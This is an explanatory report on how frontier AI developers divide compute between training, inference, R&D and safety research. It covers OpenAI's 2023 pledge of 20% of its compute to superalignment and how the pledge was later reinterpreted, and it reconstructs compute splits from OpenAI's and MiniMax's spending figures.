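# How AI developers divide their compute between training, inference and research: what is disclosed and what can be verified

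## What AI compute is used for and how a share is measured

Compute is the computing work that AI chips do, or their capacity to do it. The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run very large numbers of these chips in data centers. Some are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, and others are chips that Google and Amazon design themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their capacity from cloud companies, while Google DeepMind gets its capacity from its parent company. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July through September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a note from the research group Epoch AI.

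A chip serving customers cannot train a new model at the same time, so every developer has to divide its chips among competing uses. The resulting shares are its compute allocation. Developers probably know these shares well, since they track compute to control costs and plan large training runs months ahead, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026). They seldom publish the figures, which would show competitors how much compute a company has and how productively it does research. In 2024, many developers stopped disclosing even the compute used for individual models.

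### Training and inference

A language model is a large collection of numbers that processes text in small pieces called tokens. Training sets the numbers. Chips pass text forward through the model, compare its predictions with the real text, and then work backward to find how each number should change. Inference, which is running the trained model to produce outputs, needs only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so each token takes roughly three times as much computation in training as in inference, as Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* explains.

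Inference can use as much compute as training if a developer generates enough tokens. At the time of that analysis, now a few years old, OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or some 36 trillion a year, while a typical model was trained on about 10 trillion. Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating one, so a year of inference used about as much compute as training a typical model.

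Epoch AI argued that developers have a reason to use similar amounts of compute for training and inference. A developer can often get the same quality of answer either by training a model for longer or by using more compute at inference, for instance by having the model try a problem many times. Suppose that ten times as much training compute saves nine-tenths of the inference compute. A developer that uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference can then move to 10 and 10, reducing its total from 101 units to 20. If tenfold training instead cuts inference a hundredfold, total compute is lowest when two-thirds goes to training and one-third to inference. Only a very lopsided tradeoff between them would make one use much larger than the other.

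The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it covers only two uses of compute: inference and the training run that produces a model. Such runs took only a minority of research and development compute spending at the three companies that Denain and Wu examined in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026). The argument leaves out most of what a developer does with its research chips.

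### The uses that compete for chips

The final training run produces the version of a model that the developer releases. It starts with pre-training, in which the model learns from a very large body of text, and continues with post-training, which trains it to follow instructions and solve problems. Denain and Wu count both stages as part of the final run.

Before the final training run, researchers train small and medium-sized models to learn which ideas are worth testing at a larger scale. Some of the larger tests produce models that are never released. Developers also use compute to generate synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another. Evaluation uses more compute, because testing a model for skill or dangerous behavior means running it on many problems. R&D compute is the total used for final runs, experiments, synthetic data, evaluation and failed runs.

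Safety research is also R&D, meant to make models less likely to cause harm. It is defined by its purpose, whereas the items just listed are kinds of computing. A safety team also runs experiments, trains models and evaluates them, so even a detailed breakdown by activity will not show the safety share. Someone has to judge what each job was for. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (2026), Westover and Sheffield concede that the boundary between safety research and capabilities research, the R&D meant to make models more capable, is too fuzzy for a perfect rule.

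The rest of the compute goes to inference on finished or nearly finished models. External inference serves people outside the company, whether or not they pay. Internal inference is for the developer's own use, increasingly to run agents, which are models that write code, run experiments or analyze results over many steps with little supervision.

### Why outsiders want the split

One reason to track how developers use their compute is to judge how fast AI is developing, and perhaps to slow it. Lifland, in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), argues that nearly any limit on AI research depends on knowing what chips are being used for, even a limit that doesn't mention compute, such as a rule that delays a company's internal use of a new model. A company could break such a rule on chips that nobody monitors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding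 the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists three things the public should be able to follow: compute allocation, how much AI research is done by AI, and human oversight of AI agents.

The split can also help indicate how much AI research is done by AI. Internal inference could rise because AI is doing more of the research, or simply because the company is growing and using more compute for everything. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest comparing internal with external inference. If internal inference grows faster, automation is a more likely explanation than ordinary growth, though market demand and investor pressure also affect the ratio.

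A dispute from November 2026 over how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic shows how much such an estimate can depend on unpublished figures for R&D compute. According to Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, credited AI with 80% of the past year's acceleration. Tadepalli objects that Anthropic would have had good reason to expand its R&D compute as its researchers became more productive, and that more compute also speeds up research. The objection uses a model in which progress is proportional to labor to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45, so doubling both doubles progress, but doubling labor alone raises it by only 46%. After allowing for the extra compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. This argument infers the growth in compute from Anthropic's incentives,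 whereas a published record of R&D compute would show how much it actually grew. Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute from METR's evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states.

If a developer pledges a fraction of its compute to safety research, outsiders can't tell whether it kept the pledge without knowing both the amount used for safety research and the developer's total compute.

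### Units, and the shares they give

Spending in dollars is often the easiest figure to find because it appears in company accounts. A GPU-hour is one chip in use, or reserved, for one hour. FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform, is the usual measure of a training run. Megawatts measure the electrical power the equipment can draw. H100-equivalents express a mixed fleet as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same performance. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) calculates this by comparing each chip's rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic with the H100's 1,979 trillion operations a second.

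These units can give very different shares for the same data center. Suppose a developer serves customers on 50 megawatts of H100s and trains models on 50 megawatts of the newer GB200s. Epoch AI estimates that each H100 draws 1,453 watts and each GB200 draws 2,090 watts, and it counts each GB200 as 2.53 H100s. It also cites contract prices from August 2025 of $1.30 an hour for an H100 and $3.30 for a GB200. The resulting shares are as follows.

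| Unit | Serving customers (H100s) | Training (GB200s) | Training's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours, per hour | 34,400 | 23,900 | 41% |
| Megawatts | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| H100-equivalents | 34,400 | 60,500 | 64% |
| Dollars, per hour | $44,700 | $78,900 | 64% |

The developer could truthfully report that training takes 41%, half or nearly two-thirds of its compute, depending on the measure. Dollars and H100-equivalents give the same share here only because the two rental prices happen to be proportional to performance. Power figures are also ambiguous because a company may quote the power drawn by its computing equipment or by the whole building, including cooling, which can be 1.1 to 1.7 times as much.

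FLOP is missing from the table because it depends on utilization, the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that a workload achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. To get from FLOP to money, Denain and Wu use this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

A training run of 10^24 FLOP on chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second needs about 1.1 million GPU-hours at 25% utilization, which cost about $2.2 million at $2 an hour. Denain and Wu allow for utilization of 15% to 35% in pre-training and prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, so the same run could cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million. Estimating FLOP from a budget involves the same uncertainty.

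Utilization also differs between uses, so a use's share of spending can differ from its share of FLOP. Experiments tend to run less efficiently than final training runs because jobs fail, researchers stop to debug, and chips wait between trials, whereas engineers tune a final run to keep the hardware busy. Suppose that experiments take 75% of R&D spending at 20% utilization, final runs take the other 25% at 40% utilization, and every chip-hour has the same price. Out of 100 units of capacity, experiments then perform 75 × 0.20 = 15 units of work and final runs perform 25 × 0.40 = 10. Experiments therefore account for 75% of the spending but 60% of the FLOP, while final runs account for 25% of the spending and 40% of the FLOP.

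The right measure depends on the question. Dollars and GPU-hours show what the developer gave up to run the experiments, because they include the time a chip spends waiting on a failed job, when no one else can use it. FLOP comes closer to the amount of computation that went into the models. A FLOP figure should also state the numerical precision, because chips perform 8-bit operations faster than 16-bit ones. The H100's peak is 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, the figure given above, and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits.

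### Where the categories blur

Training and inference are hardest to separate in reinforcement learning, which developers use heavily in post-training. The model attempts a problem, often many times, and a program or another model scores the attempts. Training adjusts the model toward the ones that scored well. Producing the attempts, called rollouts, is inference, but it happens inside a training run and no customer sees them.

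Published categories classify rollouts differently. Denain and Wu include all of post-training, including rollouts, in the final run. Dean and Larsen, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), count rollouts as internal inference, along with evaluations and coding agents. Suppose a developer spends 30% of its compute on pre-training, 30% on reinforcement learning and 40% on serving customers, and rollouts make up two-thirds of the reinforcement learning. Classifying compute by purpose gives 60% training and 40% inference, while classifying it by what the chips are doing moves the rollouts to inference and gives 40% training and 60% inference.

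Rollouts also make it harder to convert dollars to FLOP, because inference generally runs at lower utilization than training. Estimates of how much lower are uncertain. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% utilization for reinforcement learning in their main text but give 1% to 10% in their appendix.

Research agents raise a similar problem. An agent that writes code for the next model is running inference, but its purpose is R&D. It may also start training jobs, which can use far more compute than the agent itself. A company that reports only the agent's tokens as AI-driven research would count most of that compute as ordinary experiments. Inference for customers can also contribute to R&D when a developer trains later models on the outputs. Dean and Larsen put such inference in its own category.

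Some chips are idle. Ai2, a nonprofit AI institute where about 150 researchers use thousands of Nvidia GPUs, distinguishes three measures in *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, an account of its own system. Availability is the share of time the hardware is healthy and ready for work. Occupancy is the share of that available time the scheduler has assigned to jobs. Utilization is how much of the chips' capacity a job uses while it runs. A cluster with 95% availability, 90% occupancy and 40% utilization would deliver about a third of its rated capacity.

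High GPU occupancy can include a lot of waste. Researchers at Ai2 asked for two to three times as many GPUs as the institute had, and some ran empty jobs to hold GPUs for debugging. A log of GPU-hours would have counted those GPUs as in use for research. Managers also tried reserving blocks of GPUs for important projects, but the blocks sat idle whenever the team holding them had nothing ready to run. This happened even though Ai2 had no outside auditor to satisfy and no promised share of compute to meet.

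### Denominator, period and unit

A percentage of compute means little unless the total it is based on is stated. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) that Anthropic estimated safety work at about 6% of its AI R&D compute for July 13–20, 2026. If R&D used two-thirds of the company's total compute, the same work would be 4% of that total. The percentage also depends on whether the total includes idle chips. In a hypothetical disclosure by Dean and Larsen, capabilities R&D accounts for 64% of compute and idle chips for 7%. Excluding idle chips from the total raises the capabilities R&D share to 69%.

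It is less clear whether a developer's total should include chips that another company controls and uses to run the developer's models. Microsoft has served OpenAI's models to its own customers on capacity that Epoch AI estimates at up to roughly a quarter of the size of OpenAI's own fleet. If a developer uses half of its own fleet for R&D, counting an extra quarter would cut the R&D share from 50% to 40%, even though no chip's use had changed. Chan and colleagues propose a different measure, which tracks compute as a percentage of all R&D spending, including salaries. That percentage can rise while the allocation of chips stays the same.

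The period over which a share is measured matters because fleets grow quickly and a large training run may fall in one week but not the next. Based on OpenAI's disclosure about itself and its memo to investors about Anthropic, Anthropic had about 74% as much data center power as OpenAI at the end of 2025. But it reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud compute over the year. Epoch AI thinks that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, so its annual spending was low relative to its December fleet, and that cheaper or less efficient chips may explain some of the gap.

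Even a listed company's executives can give a share of compute without saying what unit it is measured in. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025, but Epoch AI could not determine whether that meant half of the power, the dollars or the computing capacity.

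## OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20% of its compute for safety

In *Introducing Superalignment*, published on July 5, 2023, OpenAI promised part of its compute to superintelligence alignment, the problem of making AI systems much smarter than people follow human intent. It announced a team for this work, led by Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years. It planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human researcher, and then use a great deal of compute to run it.

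### The wording of the pledge

The promise appears twice in the announcement. Just after introducing the team, OpenAI said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort." Later in the text, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment."

Most readers would take the first sentence to mean that the new team would get the chips. The second assigns the chips to a problem rather than a team, and OpenAI added that it expected many teams to contribute. It described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and on misuse, bias and disinformation.

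OpenAI did not publish how much compute it had secured. In an interview with Filan (2023), *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike said "secured" covered all the compute OpenAI had access to or had placed purchase orders for. He said the company chose 20% because it was large enough to show that OpenAI was serious, while a much larger share would have raised doubts about whether it could still train leading models. Filan asked whether the proportion would hold as new chips arrived. Leike did not promise that it would, and said the researchers might need much less than 20% or might need to ask for more.

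That same summer, Rob Wiblin of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours asked Leike, on behalf of a skeptical listener, whether 20% of the 2023 amount would end up small next to what OpenAI spent on capabilities, since its compute was growing every year. Leike replied that it was better to compare the pledge with earlier spending on alignment, which it would raise by much more than a factor of three. He also said that the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team," since another group might scale up a method that Superalignment had invented.

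The pledge covered only compute that OpenAI had already secured, a limit that was easy to miss. Wiblin's introduction to the episode omitted it, describing the pledge as 20% of OpenAI's computational resources.

### Refused requests for chips

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months and reassigned the 25 or so people who remained. A few days later, Fortune magazine published *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), which reported what half a dozen people familiar with the team's work had said about its compute.

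All of Kahn's sources said that the team never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Between OpenAI's quarterly compute budget meetings, researchers could apply for "flex" compute, extra GPU capacity for new projects, but the company's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Fortune.

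The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said that access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and the rest of OpenAI's board majority fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. One said that the team had been short of compute from the start. Both accounts could be true, but they suggest different causes. The first suggests a loss of influence after the failed attempt to remove Altman, and the second suggests that OpenAI never budgeted for the compute it had promised.

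According to one source, no one told the team how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for the first three years and most of the commitment in the fourth.

Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, some because they feared losing their jobs or equity, and the article contains no figure for how much compute the team received. But Leike confirmed part of the story under his own name, writing after he resigned that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute." OpenAI has not published figures to contradict them. The evidence that the team received far less than 20% is therefore fairly good.

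It is harder to say whether OpenAI had broken its promise by then, because the four years run until July 2027. There was also a case for starting slowly. Leike had told Wiblin that no existing alignment method was ready to run at scale, and the plan needed the most compute at the end, once there was an automated researcher to run. That would explain a small budget if the team had little use for more chips, but OpenAI kept refusing the team's requests for them. One source told Kahn that the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas, although the team did publish experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one.

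### OpenAI's answer to the senators

On July 22, 2024, five US senators wrote to Altman with twelve questions about safety and employment practices. The first was whether OpenAI planned to honor its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. If so, they asked what steps it was taking. They asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold the promise, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Kwon wrote that OpenAI had always intended the compute for safety work across the company, not just for one team. He did not say how much of it the company had allocated so far. Altman also promised the compute to "safety efforts across the entire company" in an August 1 post on X, which NDTV (2024) reproduced.

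The three statements describe different promises:

| Statement | Share | Base | Purpose | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, July 2023 | 20% | Compute secured to date | Superintelligence alignment | Four years |
| Kwon's letter, July 2024 | At least 20% | Compute OpenAI had secured | AI safety across the company | Several years |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | At least 20% | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company | None given |

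OpenAI has a point about the team, since the 2023 announcement mentioned many teams and Leike told Wiblin the same thing long before there was any dispute. But OpenAI's description of the compute's purpose changed. In 2023 it promised compute for aligning superintelligence and treated the safety of existing products as separate work, whereas by 2024 it was describing a commitment to AI safety in general.

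That difference could be large. Leike told Filan that probably more than a hundred people across many teams were working on aligning OpenAI's current models. Much of this work used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favors the ones they prefer. Leike also said the technique makes models much more valuable commercially. If all of that work counts as safety, OpenAI could satisfy the 2024 version with work it would have done anyway to sell ChatGPT.

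OpenAI does not appear to have promised a new share of its compute since then. A 20% figure appeared again in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that monitoring models for dangerous behavior adds roughly 20% to the inference compute of the monitored jobs. If those jobs used a tenth of OpenAI's compute, monitoring them would take another 2%. This monitoring is a safeguard rather than research, though it would easily count as "safety efforts."

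The following month, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer set out the company's policy positions in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He wrote that OpenAI must direct AI's acceleration of research toward safety, but did not say how much compute that would take. OpenAI has argued elsewhere that companies like itself are uniquely placed to do alignment research that needs frontier models and significant compute. If so, outside researchers cannot easily make up for compute that a company withholds from its own safety teams.

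### What 20% could amount to

The size of the pledge depends heavily on how it is read, because OpenAI's fleet of chips grew so fast. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the fleet at 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and about 1.74 million at the end of 2025, based mainly on power figures that OpenAI disclosed. The table below applies four readings of the pledge to those estimates, using the end-of-2023 figure as a stand-in for the compute OpenAI had secured by that July. It illustrates the ambiguity and does not estimate what any safety team received.

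| Reading | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has at the time | 20,600 (20%) | 77,200 (20%) | 348,600 (20%) |
| 20% of the 2023 fleet, kept on safety throughout | 20,600 (20%) | 20,600 (5.3%) | 20,600 (1.2%) |
| A quarter of that amount each year | 5,150 (5%) | 5,150 (1.3%) | 5,150 (0.3%) |
| 1% of the 2023 fleet for three years, the rest in the fourth | 1,030 (1%) | 1,030 (0.3%) | 1,030 (0.06%) |

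*H100-equivalents in use for safety, with their share of OpenAI's total capacity at that date.*

The second and third rows differ because "20% of the compute" can mean a number of chips or an amount of chip time. If OpenAI sets aside 20,600 H100-equivalents for four years, its researchers get 82,400 chip-years. If it gives them 20% of the chip time its 2023 fleet could provide in one year, they get 20,600 chip-years, or an average of 5,150 chips over four years.

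Under the first reading, safety researchers would have about 68 times as many chips by the end of 2025 as under the third. The senators' question and Altman's post most naturally suggest the first reading, but the words "secured to date" rule it out. Under the generous second reading, OpenAI could therefore have kept its original promise in full and still have been spending only about 1% of its compute on superintelligence alignment two and a half years later.

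Epoch AI's 90% range for OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 is 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100-equivalents, so the fixed 20,600 would be between 0.9% and 1.6% of the fleet. Purchase orders could change the estimate more. Leike's definition included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, so the true base may have been larger than the 2023 fleet. Even if OpenAI had already ordered everything it was running at the end of 2024, a fifth of that would be 77,200 H100-equivalents, or only 4.4% of its capacity a year later.

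### What would make such a pledge checkable

OpenAI could have removed most of this ambiguity in a few sentences. For example, it could have promised to use at least 20,000 H100-equivalents in every quarter until June 2027 for research on aligning systems smarter than people, excluding work on released products. It could also have promised to publish the GPU-hours used at the end of each quarter. Someone with access to the company's records could then have checked the promise in the first quarter, instead of waiting to see whether most of the compute arrived in the fourth year.

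It would still be unclear whether to count the compute that OpenAI offers or the compute that its researchers use. A team of 25 may not have enough experiments ready to fill 20,000 chips, so the company can miss a target based on use through no fault of its own. Counting offers instead would let it meet the target with reserved chips that sit idle, as blocks of GPUs did at Ai2. A log of requests and refusals would help distinguish these cases. It would also have settled the most serious claim in Kahn's article, which outsiders can otherwise judge only by trusting anonymous sources or OpenAI.

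The purpose of the work is harder to establish. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that legitimate safety research can also make models more capable. The Superalignment plan is an example. Leike divided the work of an automated alignment researcher into ordinary machine-learning engineering, such as implementing and running experiments, and questions specific to alignment, such as which experiments to run. He acknowledged that a system good enough to take over much of this research could probably also do research that makes AI more capable. An auditor could not tell from such a system's GPU-hours which kind of progress they had gone toward. OpenAI would have had to name the qualifying projects in advance or let someone else classify them.

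### The call for a third of research budgets

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) proposed a more ambitious target in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* on May 20, 2024. The 25 researchers called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use, an amount they described as comparable to funding for capabilities. They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

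This target is a share of the current budget, so it would grow with the company, whereas OpenAI's fixed amount becomes a smaller share as the company grows. The target also covers much more than superintelligence alignment, including robustness, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), tests for dangerous capabilities, reducing bias, and defenses against misuse such as cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues argued that simply training bigger models with more compute would not solve these problems. A budget can pay for salaries and outside grants as well as chips, so a company could spend one-third of its budget on safety while giving safety a much smaller share of its compute.

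Even if the proposal applied only to compute, it would far exceed OpenAI's pledge. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute went to R&D in 2025. A third of that half would have been about 290,000 H100-equivalents at the end of the year, 14 times the pledge's fixed 20,600. Anthropic's one-week estimate for its own safety work was about 6% of R&D compute.

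## OpenAI, MiniMax, Z.ai and DeepSeek: the split reconstructed from spending

The estimate that OpenAI used about half of its compute for R&D in 2025 comes from reports of the company's spending by journalists who have seen some of its investor documents and accounts. Epoch AI combined those figures with rental prices for chips to estimate how much compute went to R&D and to inference, and how much of the R&D compute produced a model that OpenAI released. MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, published comparable figures themselves when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

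### OpenAI's compute in 2024

Epoch AI started from reports in The Information and The New York Times about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. The documents listed that year's spending as $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute amortized over "multiple years." Because amortization spreads a cost over several years, OpenAI could have spent more than $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule and doubled the figure to $2 billion. It then combined research with training, because outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes the two. The result was $5 billion for R&D (about 74%) and $1.8 billion for inference (about 26%). OpenAI owned few chips in 2024, so these cloud bills cover nearly all the compute it controlled.

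Epoch AI next estimated the cost of the final training runs for models that OpenAI released or announced from about the end of March 2024 to the end of March 2025. This window is later than the 2024 calendar year because a company pays to train a model some months before releasing it. GPT-4.5 was the most expensive. Epoch AI had better evidence about the chips used to train it than about the number of operations they performed, so it multiplied the number of chips by the hours they ran and the hourly price per chip.

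| Input for GPT-4.5 | Low (10th percentile) | High (90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| H100s in the cluster | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Length of the run | 90 days | 165 days |
| Price per H100-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 |

The cluster size comes from satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Goodyear, Arizona, and from another analyst's estimate. The run probably began in May and ended in September. The geometric midpoints of the ranges give a cost of 63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 per chip-hour, or about $390 million. The cost would be $130 million with every input at its low value and $1.19 billion with every input at its high value, but neither is likely. If the three inputs vary independently and follow log-normal distributions, there is an 80% chance that the cost was between about $205 million and $750 million.

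For the other models, Epoch AI estimated FLOP and converted it to dollars. It put GPT-4o at 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost $22 million to $112 million at 25% utilization and $2 an hour. Its estimate for Sora Turbo, a video model, ranges from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. For reasoning models such as o1 and o3, Epoch AI assumed that the extra training took 1% to 30% of the compute used to train the models they were built on, presumably GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. All the final runs together came to about $480 million, or 9.6% of R&D compute.

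This percentage depends a good deal on the amortization schedule. If OpenAI spent only the $1 billion on research compute in 2024, R&D falls to $4 billion and the final runs' share rises to 12%. A four-year schedule would put R&D at $7 billion and the share at 7%. The cost of the runs is even less certain. But even with every model at the high end of its range, at $3 an hour and 25% utilization, the final runs would total just under $2 billion, or 39% of $5 billion. The exact figure of 10% is therefore uncertain, but final runs took a minority of R&D compute under all of these assumptions.

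The other 90% is a remainder, so it can't be broken down into experiments, safety research and the rest.

### OpenAI's accounts for 2024 and 2025

The investor documents contained projections for the last quarter of 2024. Audited accounts for that year and the next have since leaked to the technology writer Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified them. Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, gives these totals:

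| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.50 billion |
| Revenue | $3.7 billion | $13.07 billion |

R&D spending normally includes salaries as well as chips, so the $7.81 billion figure is consistent with Epoch AI's compute estimate but doesn't confirm it. Epoch AI had found $1.8 billion of inference plausible partly because it implied a margin of about 50% on OpenAI's sales, but the audited cost of revenue, $2.65 billion, implies a gross margin of 28%. Either inference cost more than the investor documents projected, or OpenAI's cost of revenue includes a lot besides inference. If all $2.65 billion went to inference, R&D's share of compute falls from 74% to 65%.

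According to its accounts, OpenAI booked $10.59 billion of its 2025 payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute, as R&D and $6.05 billion as cost of revenue. If both sums were spent on compute, R&D took 64%. Epoch AI puts R&D's share lower, at about half. The research firm Sacra's figures are consistent with that estimate. It puts OpenAI's inference costs at $8.4 billion, or 52% of the $16.3 billion that the company reportedly spent on cloud compute.

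These figures conflict. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft came to $17.2 billion, more than its total reported cloud bill, so either the reported bill was too low or the payments covered more than compute. The $8.4 billion figure for inference also exceeds the $7.5 billion cost of revenue. OpenAI may book some inference elsewhere, for instance as marketing when it serves people who don't pay. Microsoft received $527 million under sales and marketing, but that isn't enough to close the gap, especially if the cost of revenue also includes other things.

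Payments to other suppliers could also change the split. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, calculated that Microsoft received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue. It received 55% of the R&D line, but the rest of that line combines salaries with the cost of any chips OpenAI rented from other companies. This evidence seems to support only a rough range for the R&D share, between half and two-thirds.

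The 2026 estimate is rougher because its two figures come from different sources and may not cover the same costs. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and Sacra gives a projection of $14.1 billion for inference. Subtracting inference from the total leaves 72% for R&D. That would be a large swing back from 2025, but I consider it weak evidence of a real change.

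OpenAI's final training runs may also have become a smaller part of its R&D compute after 2024. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts OpenAI's spending on R&D compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and projects $9 billion for 2025. Yet GPT-5, released that August, very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5.

Changes in post-training explain this. Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for training models to reason then made post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could get the same result with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. But developing the new methods took many experiments, so total R&D could become more expensive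 even as the final run became cheaper. Tracking OpenAI's research only by the size of its released models would have shown a decline in a year when its R&D spending nearly doubled.

### From megawatts to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI estimated how many chips OpenAI had at the end of each year from the company's disclosures of electrical power, because annual spending does not show this. The disclosed figures were 0.2 gigawatts for the end of 2023, 0.6 for the end of 2024 and 1.9 for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's documentation explains how it converted them into the fleet sizes given earlier.

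Epoch AI first adjusted OpenAI's power figure, which seems to be rounded to the nearest 0.1 gigawatts and so could be off by up to 50 megawatts. OpenAI also did not specify whether the figure covered only the computing equipment or the whole building. Epoch AI gave a 90% chance that it covered only the equipment, partly because a whole-building figure would imply a surprisingly small fleet of just over a million H100-equivalents. After these and other adjustments, its median estimate of the equipment's power at the end of 2025 was 1,950 megawatts, with a 90% range of 1,441 to 2,291.

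Epoch AI then had to guess which chips used the power. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumed that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, delayed by half a quarter to two quarters for installation. This implied that OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 included about 1.48 H100-generation chips for every chip from the newer Blackwell generation, such as the GB200.

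In a shortened version of the calculation, an H100 draws 1,453 watts and a GB200 draws 2,090, so 1.48 H100s and one GB200 together draw about 4,240 watts. A GB200 does the work of 2.53 H100s, so the combination does the work of 4.01. One megawatt therefore supplies about 945 H100-equivalents, and 1,900 megawatts supply 1.8 million. Epoch AI's full model also includes older and less efficient chips, and its median is 1.74 million.

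Epoch AI checked its estimate from power against spending. It converted the reported cloud bills into a yearly rate of spending at each year's end, then divided by the price of chip time. This gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, close to the estimate from power. For the end of 2024 it gave 506,000, compared with 386,000 from power. The calculation uses a 2024 bill of $6.8 billion, the sum of the $5 billion and $1.8 billion above, so it seems to depend on the same guess about amortization. A smaller research bill would bring the two 2024 estimates closer. Epoch AI prefers the estimate from power because it needs fewer assumptions.

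Converting power to computing capacity matters because newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI's power use grew 9.5-fold in two years, while its computing capacity grew about 17-fold. As a result, R&D capacity roughly tripled in a year even though its share of the total fell. It rose from an estimated 284,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, assuming a 74% share of the fleet, to about 870,000 a year later, assuming a 50% share.

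### What MiniMax and Z.ai itemize

MiniMax makes language, speech and video models and sells them through its own apps and to other developers. It rents its compute, and its draft prospectus splits the cloud bill into inference and training. MiniMax counts costs that directly support a commercial product as inference, which covers processing users' prompts and returning the results. It counts model training, architecture experiments, large-scale evaluation and early prototypes as training, which it reports under R&D.

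| MiniMax's cloud spending | 2023 | 2024 | January–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | $47.2 million | $140.6 million | $142.4 million |
| Inference | $4.1 million | $26.0 million | $38.0 million |
| Training's share | 92% | 84% | 79% |

This is a better record than anything OpenAI has released because it uses the same categories for several years. Spending shifted toward inference as MiniMax gained customers. In the first nine months of 2025, inference spending was about double what it was in the same months of 2024, while training spending rose 38%. Growth continued after the listing. In the first half of 2026, MiniMax's R&D expenses, including staff, were $296.9 million and its cost of sales was $95.8 million.

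Classifying compute as training or inference affects gross profit, which investors care about, because inference is a cost of sales and training is not. MiniMax's gross profit for those nine months of 2025 was $12.5 million. Reclassifying $10 million of inference as training would have raised it by 80% without changing the company's overall loss. Developers therefore have a reason to put doubtful cases under R&D, and their auditors have a reason to examine those cases closely.

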